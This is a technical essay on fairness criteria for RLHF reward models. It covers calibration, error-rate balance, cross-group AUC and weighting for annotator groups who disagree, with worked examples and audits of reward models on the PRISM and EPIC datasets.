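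Groups can fail the condition even if they agree completely about which responses are better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual model of human choice, in which a "rationality parameter" controls how consistently people choose the response with the higher reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) expresses the same idea as a temperature that divides every difference in reward. If a labeler chooses the better response in a pair 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that rate to 75%. If group B shared group A's ranking but labeled at about 2.6 times the temperature, it would choose the better response 70% of the time where group A does so 90% of the time, as in the example.

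Noise is only one possible cause. Group B may have received pairs of more similar quality, or its members may disagree with each other. The model may also have been trained on too few of the group's choices to learn its preferences, so it gives moderate scores that are calibrated but coarse.

The average scores are 0.82 and 0.58 in all these cases, but the remedies differ. If the members of group B split 70 to 30 on every pair, no calibrated score can raise their average above 0.58. If they split 90 to 10 and the model can't predict which response most of them prefer, more data from group B could close the whole gap. Having several people from the group judge the same pair would help a developer distinguish the two situations.

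### What it costs to equalize the averages

When group B cannot be predicted any better, the withholding method of Pleiss and colleagues makes group A's scores worse instead. The false negative rates are 0.18 and 0.42, and a constant score of 0.5 has a rate of 0.5, so the share of group A's scores to replace with 0.5 is

α = (0.42 − 0.18) / (0.5 − 0.18) = 0.75

Replacing three quarters of group A's scores with 0.5 lowers its average for preferred responses to 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.58, as required. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, below group B's 70%.

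The method works better here than on risk scores in two respects. Both groups' calibrated scores lie on the same line, FNR = FPR, so equalizing one error rate across the groups also equalizes the other. A solution also always exists, unlike on the COMPAS data, because a constant score has the same error rates in both groups and no calibrated score has higher ones.

Withholding does not fit a reward model well, however. A pairwise score of 0.5 means that both responses have the same reward, so each must beat any third response with the same probability. A developer therefore can't set random pairs to 0.5 and leave the other scores unchanged. For three quarters of group A's prompts, the developer would have to give equal rewards to all the responses to each prompt. The reward model would then give the policy no information about what group A wants on those prompts.

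A gentler method is to shrink the differences between rewards. Dividing group A's differences by about 5.4 turns its scores of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.6 and 0.4. The average for preferred responses is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and accuracy stays at 90% because every ranking is unchanged. But the scores are no longer calibrated, since a score of 0.6 now goes with a 90% chance that the annotator prefers the first response. In the standard training objective, dividing the rewards by 5.4 has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the KL penalty by 5.4, so on group A's prompts the policy would move much less toward the responses that group A prefers.

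There might also be a more informative score that satisfies all the conditions, but finding one can be hard. Kleinberg and colleagues consider groups with equal base rates and require cases with identical features to receive identical scores, as an ordinary reward model ensures. Deciding whether any non-constant score is then calibrated and balanced is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. Their proof relies on the averages being exactly equal, so the result matters little to a developer who would accept a gap of a point or two.

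### Labels on single responses

All of this depends on annotators choosing between two responses. When they judge one response at a time, such as by labeling it safe or unsafe, no coin toss fixes the base rate, and groups can differ in how often they approve. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) studied 252 raters who judged 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called that conversation unsafe.

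That is a single conversation, picked as an illustration, and the theorem concerns base rates over a whole dataset. Average differences between groups may be much smaller. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance, or 7% once the model allowed traits to interact. If the groups' base rates are only a few points apart, the conflict between calibration and balance is mild.

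The rule developers use to build a label can also magnify small differences between groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 36,400 safety ratings, just over 60% of them "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". If one group answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time and another 3%, and the answers were independent, 28% of the first group's overall ratings would be "unsafe" and 39% of the second's. Real answers are correlated, which would weaken the effect.

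Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, provides evidence about what comparisons remove. The data are ratings from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people gave to chatbot responses in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. Raj models each person's rating as a straight line in the reward model's score r:

rating = α · r + β + noise

The offset β is how generously the person rates in general, and the slope α is how strongly their rating responds to the reward. Estimating both for each person reduced the prediction error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for everybody. Estimating only the offsets for each person reduced it by 7.5%, and estimating only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%.

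When one person compares two responses, the offset β cancels, because (α · r₁ + β) − (α · r₂ + β) = α · (r₁ − r₂). The slope α remains, and the larger it is relative to the noise, the more consistently the person chooses the response with the higher reward. Comparisons therefore remove the differences in offset that make base rates unequal, but differences in slope still make some groups' choices more predictable than others'.

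This matters for groups to the extent that generosity correlates with group membership. Raj tested six traits, including age, region and education. Only gender had a statistically significant relation to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Most of the differences in that dataset were between individuals and would largely average out within a group.

### Pairs whose order has a meaning

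Unequal base rates can also return without any new labels. If each pair contains one response that refuses the user's request and one that complies, and the refusal is always listed first, the base rate becomes the share of comparisons in which a group prefers the refusal. In the table, two groups have each judged 300 such pairs, and the score is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the refusal.

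| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: prefer refusal / prefer compliance | 160 / 40 | 40 / 10 |
| Score 0.2: prefer refusal / prefer compliance | 20 / 80 | 50 / 200 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| Missed preferences for refusal | 11% | 56% |
| Missed preferences for compliance | 33% | 5% |

The score is calibrated within both groups. If the developer shuffles the pairs, it also passes every other test, because in each group half of the scores are 0.8 and half are 0.2, the average score for preferred responses is 0.68, and accuracy is 80%. With refusals listed first, the reward model misses more than half of group B's preferences for refusal and a third of group A's preferences for compliance. Shuffling combines these two kinds of error and hides that the groups have them in opposite proportions.

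The theorem applies fully to the ordered pairs. Whether the imbalance is concerning depends on what the order represents. A group that often gets help when it wanted a refusal has a different complaint from one that gets refusals when it wanted help. Order also matters when a pair compares a response in a dialect with one in standard English, because consistent errors in favor of standard English would push the policy away from the dialect. If nobody cares which of the two properties a response has, shuffling the responses within each pair loses nothing.

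### The trap of listing the winner first

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response before the rejected one. If a developer computes fairness criteria on the stored order, with "the annotator prefers the first" as the label, every case gets the label 1. Half of the criteria then become meaningless, and the rest no longer mean the same thing.

Because the label never varies, there are no negative cases, and so no false positive rate or second balance condition. Calibration would require every score to be 1, so a score of 0.9 would fail even if it were the correct probability. Separation becomes the same as independence, since conditioning on a constant label has no effect. Independence normally does not depend on the annotators' choices, but here it compares how much probability the model gives to the responses each group chose, which would be 0.82 and 0.58 in the earlier example.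 A developer might report this gap as a failure of demographic parity when it is a difference in how well the model predicts each group's choices.

That difference may well be worth reporting under its own name. Choi and colleagues store each pair with the winner first, which would make a label for the preferred position constant. They avoid this because their Y depends on the model's ranking, but equalized odds then conditions on whether the model ranked the pair correctly. Shuffling the order within each pair before computing the criteria restores their usual meaning.

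### Ranking and cross-group AUC

So far each case has been a pair of responses. Researchers who study ranking instead treat each item as a case and ask whether good items rank above bad ones. The groups then consist of items, such as jokes about women and jokes about men, or responses in different dialects.

A standard measure of a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, take the two items from different groups and call the result the cross-group AUC, or xAUC:

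xAUC(A, B) = P(a positive item from A scores higher than a negative item from B)

Under this criterion, xAUC(A, B) should equal xAUC(B, A). If harmless jokes are the positive items, a harmless joke about women should outscore an offensive joke about men as often as a harmless joke about men outscores an offensive joke about women.

Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data, with defendants who did not reoffend as the positive cases and violent reoffenders as the negative ones. Its scores were calibrated by group, and the ordinary AUC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.74) than among white defendants (0.70). But the model ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, while it ranked a white defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a Black violent reoffender 81% of the time.

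They also show that if scores follow normal distributions, a gap can appear even when the groups have equal average scores, because the scores are less precise for one group. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) discusses xAUC alongside a related criterion, pairwise ranking fairness, which requires positive items from each group to outrank negative items from the whole population equally often. Beutel and colleagues, who introduced this criterion, proved that calibration does not guarantee it.

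For reward models, the results depend on what counts as a case. If the cases are randomly ordered pairs, the two xAUC values are always equal, no matter how poorly the model performs for one group. Swapping the responses turns a positive case with score s into a negative case with score 1 − s. A positive case from A therefore ranks above a negative case from B when s_A > 1 − s_B, and a positive case from B ranks above a negative case from A when s_B > 1 − s_A. Both conditions are equivalent to s_A + s_B > 1. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, both xAUC values are 0.9. The pairwise ranking fairness values do differ, at 0.9 for group A and 0.8 for group B if the groups are equally large.

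A developer should therefore compute xAUC on single responses or on pairs with a meaningful order. With single responses, only comparisons between responses to the same prompt are safe, because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts.

### Matched pair calibration

Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, build that restriction into a test. For each query, they find pairs of items from different groups whose scores are almost equal, with the item from the group under study scoring slightly lower. They then average the difference in outcomes:

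average of (outcome of the group's item − outcome of the other item)

If the scores value both groups correctly, the result should be close to zero. A positive result means the group's items turn out better than equally scored items outside the group, so the ranking undervalues them.

With a reward model, the query is a prompt and the items are responses. If the outcome is 1 for the response the annotator chose and 0 for the other, the test is whether annotators choose the dialect response half the time among pairs whose rewards are nearly equal. If they choose it 60% of the time, the measure is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This tests calibration of the ordered-pair score at a single value, 0.5.

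The test can detect gaps that remain after ordinary calibration by group. Korevaar and colleagues ranked films for users of MovieLens, a dataset of ratings from half a star to five stars, and treated genres as groups. Documentaries received ratings 0.28 stars higher than films with nearly the same score for the same user. After the researchers calibrated the scores for each genre, a gap of 0.07 stars remained, even though they fitted and tested the calibration on the same data. Calibration averages over all users, so errors in opposite directions for different users can cancel. The same could happen across prompts in a reward model that scored a dialect too low in medical answers and too high in jokes.

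According to Korevaar and colleagues, the tension between matched pair calibration and pairwise ranking fairness extends the older one between calibration and error rates. The first section's table shows a similar tension between matched pair calibration and xAUC. Its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are calibrated in both groups, so equally scored cases have equal outcomes on average. Matched pair calibration therefore holds if all the cases belong to one query. But the base rates are 50% in group A and 32% in group B. If ties count as half, a positive case from group A outranks a negative one from group B 87% of the time, while a positive case from group B outranks a negative one from group A only 65% of the time. Raising group B's scores would narrow this gap, but its cases would then have worse outcomes on average than equally scored cases from group A.

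Kallus and Zhou tried such an adjustment on the COMPAS data. They transformed the disadvantaged group's scores, which brought the two xAUC values to 0.72 each and lowered the overall AUC only from 0.74 to 0.73. They doubt that adjustment is generally appropriate, and they note that when base rates differ, calling an xAUC gap unfair assumes that positive cases from each group should face the same risk of being misranked. The two measures are more useful together. If xAUC differs between dialects but annotators split evenly on near-ties, the gap is more likely to come from different base rates or from responses that are harder to judge, and a bonus for one dialect would not make the rankings of near-ties more accurate.

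## One score for groups of annotators who disagree

Two annotator groups can label the same response differently, whereas a defendant has only one outcome. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B approve of the same joke, nobody can look up which group's label is correct.

The usual notation starts with each annotator's probability of preferring the first response in a pair to the second. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the population's preference as the average of these probabilities. If each annotator would choose the same way every time they saw the pair, the average is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. Averaging within each group gives p_A for group A and p_B for group B.

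According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Baan and colleagues showed that a common measure of calibration error is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct label. To fix this, the 2026 paper draws one annotator's label at random and counts it as the outcome. A score of 0.7 is then calibrated if 70% of such draws are positive.

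This suggests treating each judgment as a case, instead of each response. A case then consists of a response, the group of the person judging it and that person's verdict, and the same response appears once among group A's cases and once among group B's. In an invented example, both groups judge the same 100 responses:

| | Score 0.8 (50 responses) | Score 0.2 (50 responses) | All 100 responses |
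|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approves of | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Group B approves of | 35 | 5 | 40 |

### What a group-blind score can satisfy

A group-blind score doesn't depend on who is judging. If both groups judge the same responses, their cases have the same scores, so independence (demographic parity) holds automatically. In the table, half of each group's cases score 0.8. A reward model trained only on group A's labels would also satisfy demographic parity, and so would a random number generator that gave each response one score. Testing for it is therefore informative only if the groups judge different material, for example if group A labels medical answers and group B labels jokes.

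Sufficiency fails in the table. Group A approves of 90% of the high-scoring responses and group B of 70%, and at the low score the figures are 30% and 10%. The gap is 20 percentage points at both scores, which is also the difference between the groups' overall approval rates. That is no coincidence. Because the scores have the same distribution in both groups, averaging the gap over all the scores always gives

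average of [P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) − P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)] = P(Y = 1 | G = A) − P(Y = 1 | G = B)

The right side doesn't involve the score. A different reward model could make the gap larger at some scores and smaller at others, but the average would stay at 20 points. Sufficiency requires every gap to be zero, so no group-blind score can satisfy it when approval rates differ.

Separation fails as well. Of the responses that group A approves of, 75% have the high score, compared with 87.5% for group B, because group A is more lenient and approves of more lower-scoring responses. Since independence holds automatically, the earlier conflict between independence and separation applies, and only an uninformative score can satisfy separation.

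A risk score that predicts perfectly is exempt from the Kleinberg theorem, but a single score can't perfectly predict the judgments of groups that disagree. If one group approves of a response and the other doesn't, the score would have to be both 1 and 0.

### Why better accuracy does not shrink the gap

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, extend the earlier link between accuracy and balance to any score that is calibrated on the pooled data:

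net imbalance + net miscalibration = mean squared error × (group A's share of positive labels − its share of negative labels)

Net miscalibration adds up the gaps between the groups in approval at each score, and net imbalance adds up the gaps in their average scores within each label. Both weight each gap by the number of cases involved and how evenly those cases are split between the groups. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget and conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

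That conclusion needs care when the groups rate the same items. The scores in the table are calibrated on the pooled judgments and have a mean squared error of 0.16. Group A supplies 60% of the approvals and 40% of the disapprovals, a difference of 0.2, so the budget is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. This is the sum of a net miscalibration of 0.05 and a net imbalance of −0.018. If every response scored 0.5 instead, the budget would rise to 0.05, but net miscalibration would still be 0.05 and there would be no imbalance.

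The informative score has the smaller total only because it adds an imbalance in the opposite direction from group A's lenient approvals, and this partly cancels the miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin note that violations in opposite directions can offset each other in the identity, and that this doesn't make the offset ethically acceptable. A developer who minimized the total on shared items would favor scores whose violations cancel.

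### When approval rates are equal

If the groups approve equally often, separation and sufficiency become the same condition. Write p for the shared approval rate. By Bayes' rule,

P(S = s | Y = 1, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) · P(S = s) / p

P(S = s) and p are the same for both groups, so the left side is equal across groups exactly when the approval rate at that score is equal across groups. The same reasoning applies to disapprovals. A group-blind score therefore satisfies both criteria or neither.

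This is specific to shared items. In general, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains, a score that satisfies both criteria must have the same joint distribution with the label in every group, unless some combination of score, label and group never occurs. On shared items with equal approval rates, either criterion alone ensures that the joint distribution is the same in every group.

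The two violations are even equal in size. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure them by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. They measure a violation of sufficiency by how much the group reveals about the label once the score is known, and a violation of separation by how much it reveals about the score once the label is known. Subtracting their formulas for the two gives

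sufficiency violation − separation violation = I(group; label) − I(group; score)

On shared items the last term is zero. If the approval rates are also equal, the remaining term on the right is zero too, and the two violations are identical. If the rates differ, the sufficiency violation is larger. With the rates in the table, it is larger by about 0.03 bits, whatever the score. In Hertweck and Räz's experiments, on three standard datasets where each person has a single outcome, training a model to satisfy either sufficiency or separation did not improve the other. With shared items and equal approval rates, improving one always improves the other.

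Comparisons in random order meet this condition. Suppose half of the pairs score 0.7 and the other half 0.3. Group A picks the first response in 90% of the pairs that score 0.7 and in 10% of those that score 0.3, while group B picks it half the time at both scores. Both violations are about 0.15 bits. But Elzayn and Goldin's net measures are zero, because the gaps of +40 and −40 percentage points cancel, so an auditor who reported only the net measures would miss both violations.

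A score can also pass both criteria while the groups disagree about every pair. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B prefer the more detailed response in each pair, and the reward model scores both responses equally. If the responses are shown in random order, each group picks the first one half the time, which matches the predicted probability of 0.5. The score is calibrated within both groups and satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency, but it doesn't help choose a response for anyone.

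### Dividing the error between two groups

The conflict in this last example is between the groups, and the criteria don't capture it. It shows up when we measure how well the score fits each group's preferences.

Take one pair of responses, and let q be the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first. The expected squared error for a member of group A is

p_A(1 − p_A) + (p_A − q)²

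The first term comes from disagreement within group A and would remain even if the group had a model to itself. The second term is the excess error, the price group A pays for sharing a score. If training gives weight w to group A and 1 − w to group B, it minimizes

w(p_A − q)² + (1 − w)(p_B − q)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best single prediction:

q = w · p_A + (1 − w) · p_B

The logarithmic loss used to train reward models has the same minimum for a single pair. With d = p_A − p_B, the prediction is (1 − w)d away from group A's preference and wd away from group B's, so the excess errors are

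group A: (1 − w)²d²

group B: w²d²

For the pair above, p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.2 and d = 0.6. If group A supplies 80% of the labels and every label counts equally, then w = 0.8 and the prediction is 0.68. The excess error is 0.0144 for group A and 0.2304 for group B. If the two groups have equal weight instead, the prediction is 0.5 and each group has an excess error of 0.09.

At w = 0.8, group B's error is 16 times group A's, although group A has only four times as many labels. The ratio of the errors is the square of the ratio of the weights, regardless of how much the groups disagree. No choice of weight removes the conflict, because the prediction's distances from p_A and p_B always add up to d. Predictions outside the range between p_A and p_B are worse for both groups.

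Equal weights also raise the mean excess error from 0.0576 to 0.09 over all the judgments in the example, four fifths of which come from group A. Whether to accept this depends on what the average is supposed to represent. Coyne sees little reason for further weighting by group if annotators only extend the designers' judgment. Such weighting may be justified if annotators supply evidence or have authority, since the number of labels each group provided is then a poor guide to how much it should count.

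Two groups can have equal excess errors but different total errors. Suppose 90% of group A prefers the first response and group B is evenly split. Equal weights give a prediction of 0.7 and an excess error of 0.04 for each group, but the total errors are 0.13 for group A and 0.29 for group B, because group B's members disagree with each other more. The only prediction that equalizes the total errors is 0.5, which makes both 0.25 but leaves group A with all of the excess error. A developer who wants to equalize errors should therefore first subtract the part that comes from disagreement within each group.

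### Rankings and the limit on accuracy

Many uses of a reward model depend only on which response scores higher. With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction stays above 0.5 for every w above 0.5, so group A's preferred response scores higher. Raising group B's weight from 20% to 49% sharply reduces the squared error for group B but does not change the output of best-of-N sampling. The weight matters more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward difference affects how far the policy moves. That difference falls from 0.75 at w = 0.8 to about 0.02 at w = 0.51.

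A smaller group can win if it is more united. If 55% of group A and 10% of group B prefer the first response, the prediction is 0.46 even with w = 0.8, so group B's choice wins. This depends on keeping the individual labels. If the developer first replaced them with each group's majority choice, the first response would win the weighted vote 0.8 to 0.2.

Accuracy is subject to a simple limit. Suppose the groups' majority choices differ on a fraction f of the items. On each of those items, a group-blind prediction matches exactly one of the two majorities. On the others it can match both. The two accuracies therefore satisfy

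accuracy for A + accuracy for B ≤ 2(1 − f) + f = 2 − f

If the majorities differ on 26% of items, the accuracies add up to at most 1.74. At best, the model could match each group on 87% of items, or one group on all of them and the other on 74%. If it were right on only 90% of the undisputed items, the accuracies would add up to about 1.59, or about 80% each if it divided the disputed items evenly.

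A developer can therefore achieve accuracy parity on shared items, unlike sufficiency when approval rates are unequal, but does so by choosing which group's judgment the score matches on each disputed item. If the score matches group A's judgment on jokes and group B's on medical answers, it may be equally accurate for both groups while both are unhappy with the arrangement, and the parity figure would not show their dissatisfaction.

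### Improving the fit for both groups at once

The weighting formula describes the best possible single score. A real model may be far from it, and then both groups can gain.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) give an example from content moderation. They showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups of people, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. They then combined these labels with an older dataset and trained two kinds of classifier. One gave every label equal weight. The other took a majority vote among several classifiers, each trained on a different demographic group's labels. Because the older data mostly lacked personal opinions, the classifiers predicted what annotators thought the average American would say.

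The ensemble had significantly higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of label) for eight of nine broad demographic groups. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.0% to 68.4% for White annotators and from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White annotators, so the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Taking a majority vote among several models often improves accuracy by itself, so the equal weights may not have caused the improvement.

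Training on a group's own labels also did not reliably help that group most. A classifier trained only on non-White annotators' labels was more accurate for White annotators (58.1%) than for non-White ones (55.6%). Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the disagreement within each group may partly explain this. If so, some of the gap needs a remedy other than reweighting.

### Men's and women's judgments of irony

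Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested a shared model on annotators who disagree despite having nearly equal base rates. They used EPIC, a dataset of 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit. Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues report in *EPIC* that 39 men and 35 women from five English-speaking countries judged whether the replies were ironic. The men called 32.3% of replies ironic and the women 30.4%, yet the majority verdicts of the two groups differed on 26% of items.

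Bisharat and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the majority label. They then adjusted its output probabilities to fit the annotators' actual split, a step they call label calibration. Finally, they trained a model on the split itself, so a reply that three of five annotators found ironic had a target of 60%. They compared each model's predictions with the men's and the women's labels separately, over ten divisions of the data and five training runs. They measured error with the Brier score, here the squared difference between predicted and actual shares, summed over the two labels, so lower scores are better.

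| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| The same, after label calibration | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained on the label distribution | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

Most of the improvement came from calibration, which reduced the model's overconfidence. Training on the distribution added a small but statistically significant gain for both groups. The gap between them did not narrow, and its change between the last two models was not significant.

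Bisharat and colleagues attribute the gap to the shared model's single prediction per comment, which can't represent which group holds which view. That explains why the model can't fit both groups perfectly, but not why it fits women's labels worse. By the weighting formula, a shared model could favour women if their labels were given more weight, though it would then fit men's labels less well. If the number of labels was proportional to the number of annotators, men supplied about 53% of them, so the weights were nearly equal. Even if the squared difference between men's and women's true shares averaged 0.1, which would be large, the unequal weights would account for only about 0.01 of the gap.

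Part of the gap may be noise. EPIC has an average of 4.72 labels per item, roughly 2.5 from men and 2.2 from women. An estimate of a share p from m labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, so the women's recorded shares are noisier and harder for any model to match. If disagreement is equally common within each group, a rough calculation suggests that the extra noise could account for up to 0.02 of the gap. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend measuring each group's gap against its own noise floor. Frenda and colleagues' data give another reason to suspect noise, because the individual women agreed with the overall majority slightly more than the men did. The women's average agreement score was 0.478 and the men's was 0.466, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

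The 26% figure probably also overstates how often men and women disagree as groups. Suppose gender had no effect on anyone's verdict and each label was equally likely to come from a man or a woman. The men's and women's majorities would then be opposed on 37.5% of items whose five labels split three to two, and on about 6% of those that split four to one. About 31% of EPIC's items split three to two and 36% split four to one. Chance alone would therefore produce opposite majorities on about 14% of items, and more if tied groups count as having a majority.

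The result is still useful because it shows that a better-calibrated shared model can help both groups without changing the difference between them. But it comes from a single division into two groups on a low-stakes task, and the results could differ for judgments of harm.

### Letting the prediction depend on the group

All of these limits assume a group-blind score. A developer can drop that assumption by training a separate reward model for each group or by giving one model the annotator's group as an input.

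*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) takes the latter approach to detecting toxic posts. Its multi-task model has a shared part that processes the post, a small module for each annotator group and another for each group that a post may target. To predict how Black annotators would judge a post about Asian people, the model adds the outputs of the "Black annotator" and "Asian target" modules. Each training label updates only the shared part and the two relevant modules. Because the model adds module outputs, four annotator groups and four target groups need eight modules instead of one for each of the sixteen combinations, which helps when some combinations have few labels.

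The model can thus predict that one group will call a post toxic and another will not, but a moderation system still has to keep or delete the post. Gupta and colleagues average the groups' predictions using weights π(a, t), which set how much annotator group a counts for posts about group t. With two groups, the final prediction is w · p_A + (1 − w) · p_B, the same formula as before. The groups still disagree, but the developer now chooses the weights explicitly and can vary them by topic and change them without retraining. In pooled training, the weights depend on how many labels each group provided.

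Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to annotators from the group a post was about. They tested the model on a hate speech dataset with Asian, Black, Latinx and White groups, and measured recall, the share of toxic posts that the model flags. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest recall was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for a model that received the annotator's group as extra words in its input and 0.29 for one that received only the target group. Recall was higher for all four groups than with either alternative, so the gap did not narrow by lowering recall for any group. The model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged 0.65 across groups, against 0.55 and 0.49 for the alternatives.

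These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from EPIC. Each group's recall is measured on posts about that group, so the groups are not judging shared items, and differences in how common or obvious the toxic posts are can affect recall. The experiment also lacks a group-blind model trained on the full distribution of labels, which would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the annotator's group. Both the model and the text-based alternative had this information, so the comparison between them suggests that how a model uses it matters. Knowing the group also does not make every group equally easy to predict, since the model caught 70% of the toxic posts about Black people and 53% of those about Asian people, which still leaves a gap of 0.17.

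## How well existing reward models fit different groups

The evidence on groups so far comes from irony and toxicity classifiers, but four studies in 2025 audited reward models themselves. These studies define groups differently, and only some of them compare the model with what group members chose.

### PRISM

Two of the four use PRISM, the dataset behind Raj's estimates of how generously people rate. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), few datasets allow this kind of study of personal preferences. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers worldwide, including samples meant to match the British and US censuses. Participants answered a survey about themselves and how they want a chatbot to behave. About 1,400 of them then talked with chatbots.

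Participants began each conversation by writing a prompt about anything, about their values, or about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and at every later turn the participant rated two of its responses. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

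### Agreement with each group's choices

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used these ratings to audit nine openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They split each set of rated responses into pairs and checked whether the reward model gave the higher score to the response the participant had rated higher. For a group s,

agreement rate α(s) = pairs on which the model and the participant agree / all pairs rated by members of s

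agreement disparity = highest α(s) − lowest α(s)

The agreement rate is the reward model's accuracy for that group, so a disparity of zero is accuracy parity. If a participant gives both responses the same rating, the scoring rule records a preference for the second one. The model can match such a label only by chance, so a group that often gives equal ratings will seem harder to fit than it is.

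Li and colleagues computed the disparity for nine traits. The table shows six of them, with gaps in percentage points. The p-values come from a chi-squared test of whether the match between model and participants differs by group. The chance column is a rough calculation explained below the table.

| Trait | Groups | People in smallest group | Gaps across the nine models (median) | Average gap from chance alone | Models with p < 0.05 |
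|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 (2.3) | 1.4 | 4 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 (4.4) | 1.3 | 8 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 (6.0) | 3.7 | 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 (7.4) | 3.4 | 4 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 (10.1) | 7 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most to how well reward models fit people. But the gap between the best-fit and worst-fit groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and it grows faster if some are tiny. PRISM has three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. Judging from the published counts, the three Sikhs supplied about 140 pairs and the non-religious participants about 32,000.

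Most of the difference between religion and gender in the table could come from the sizes of the groups. If a reward model's true agreement rate were 65% for every group, and all pairs were independent, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points between the ten religious groups, but only 1.4 points between the three genders. The typical gap is largest relative to the gap expected by chance for age (3.4 times) and location (2.5 times), and is only about 1.4 times the chance gap for religion.

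Even these figures are too favourable to the audit, because the pairs are not independent. Each participant supplied about 45 of them, and four responses to one prompt yield six overlapping pairs. If the model's successes and failures on one person's pairs had a correlation of just 0.02, the gap from chance for religion would rise to about 10 points, the median that Li and colleagues found. A chi-squared test that treats the pairs as independent will also return p-values that are too small.

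A low p-value also doesn't show that the largest gap is real. A two-point difference between Christians (about 20,000 pairs) and non-religious participants (about 32,000) would be highly significant by itself, while the ten-point gap might come from the three Sikh participants. The model RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B has a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22. A better audit would resample participants rather than individual pairs, report a confidence interval for each group, and merge or drop groups of fewer than a few dozen people.

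The differences between reward models are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be fairer, though they warn that training data may explain this. Averaged over the nine traits, the 13-billion-parameter model has the largest gap (6.6 points) and a 7-billion-parameter model has the smallest (4.4), so the pattern is weak at best. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has one of the smallest gaps for English proficiency but the largest for religion.

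### Different prompts or different tastes

Even a gap well above chance may come from differences in the groups' prompts rather than from a reward model that favours one group's tastes. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the groups did not judge the same items. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and that Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region.

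A reward model can be more accurate for one group than another simply because the groups ask about different topics. Suppose two groups would make identical choices on any given pair, and a reward model predicts 80% of choices about travel and 70% of choices about politics. If one group splits its prompts evenly between the topics and the other asks about travel 80% of the time, the accuracies are 75% and 78%. The three-point gap is not evidence that the model learned one group's preferences better. The later turns add to the problem, because they compare two responses from whichever model the participant had preferred at the start.

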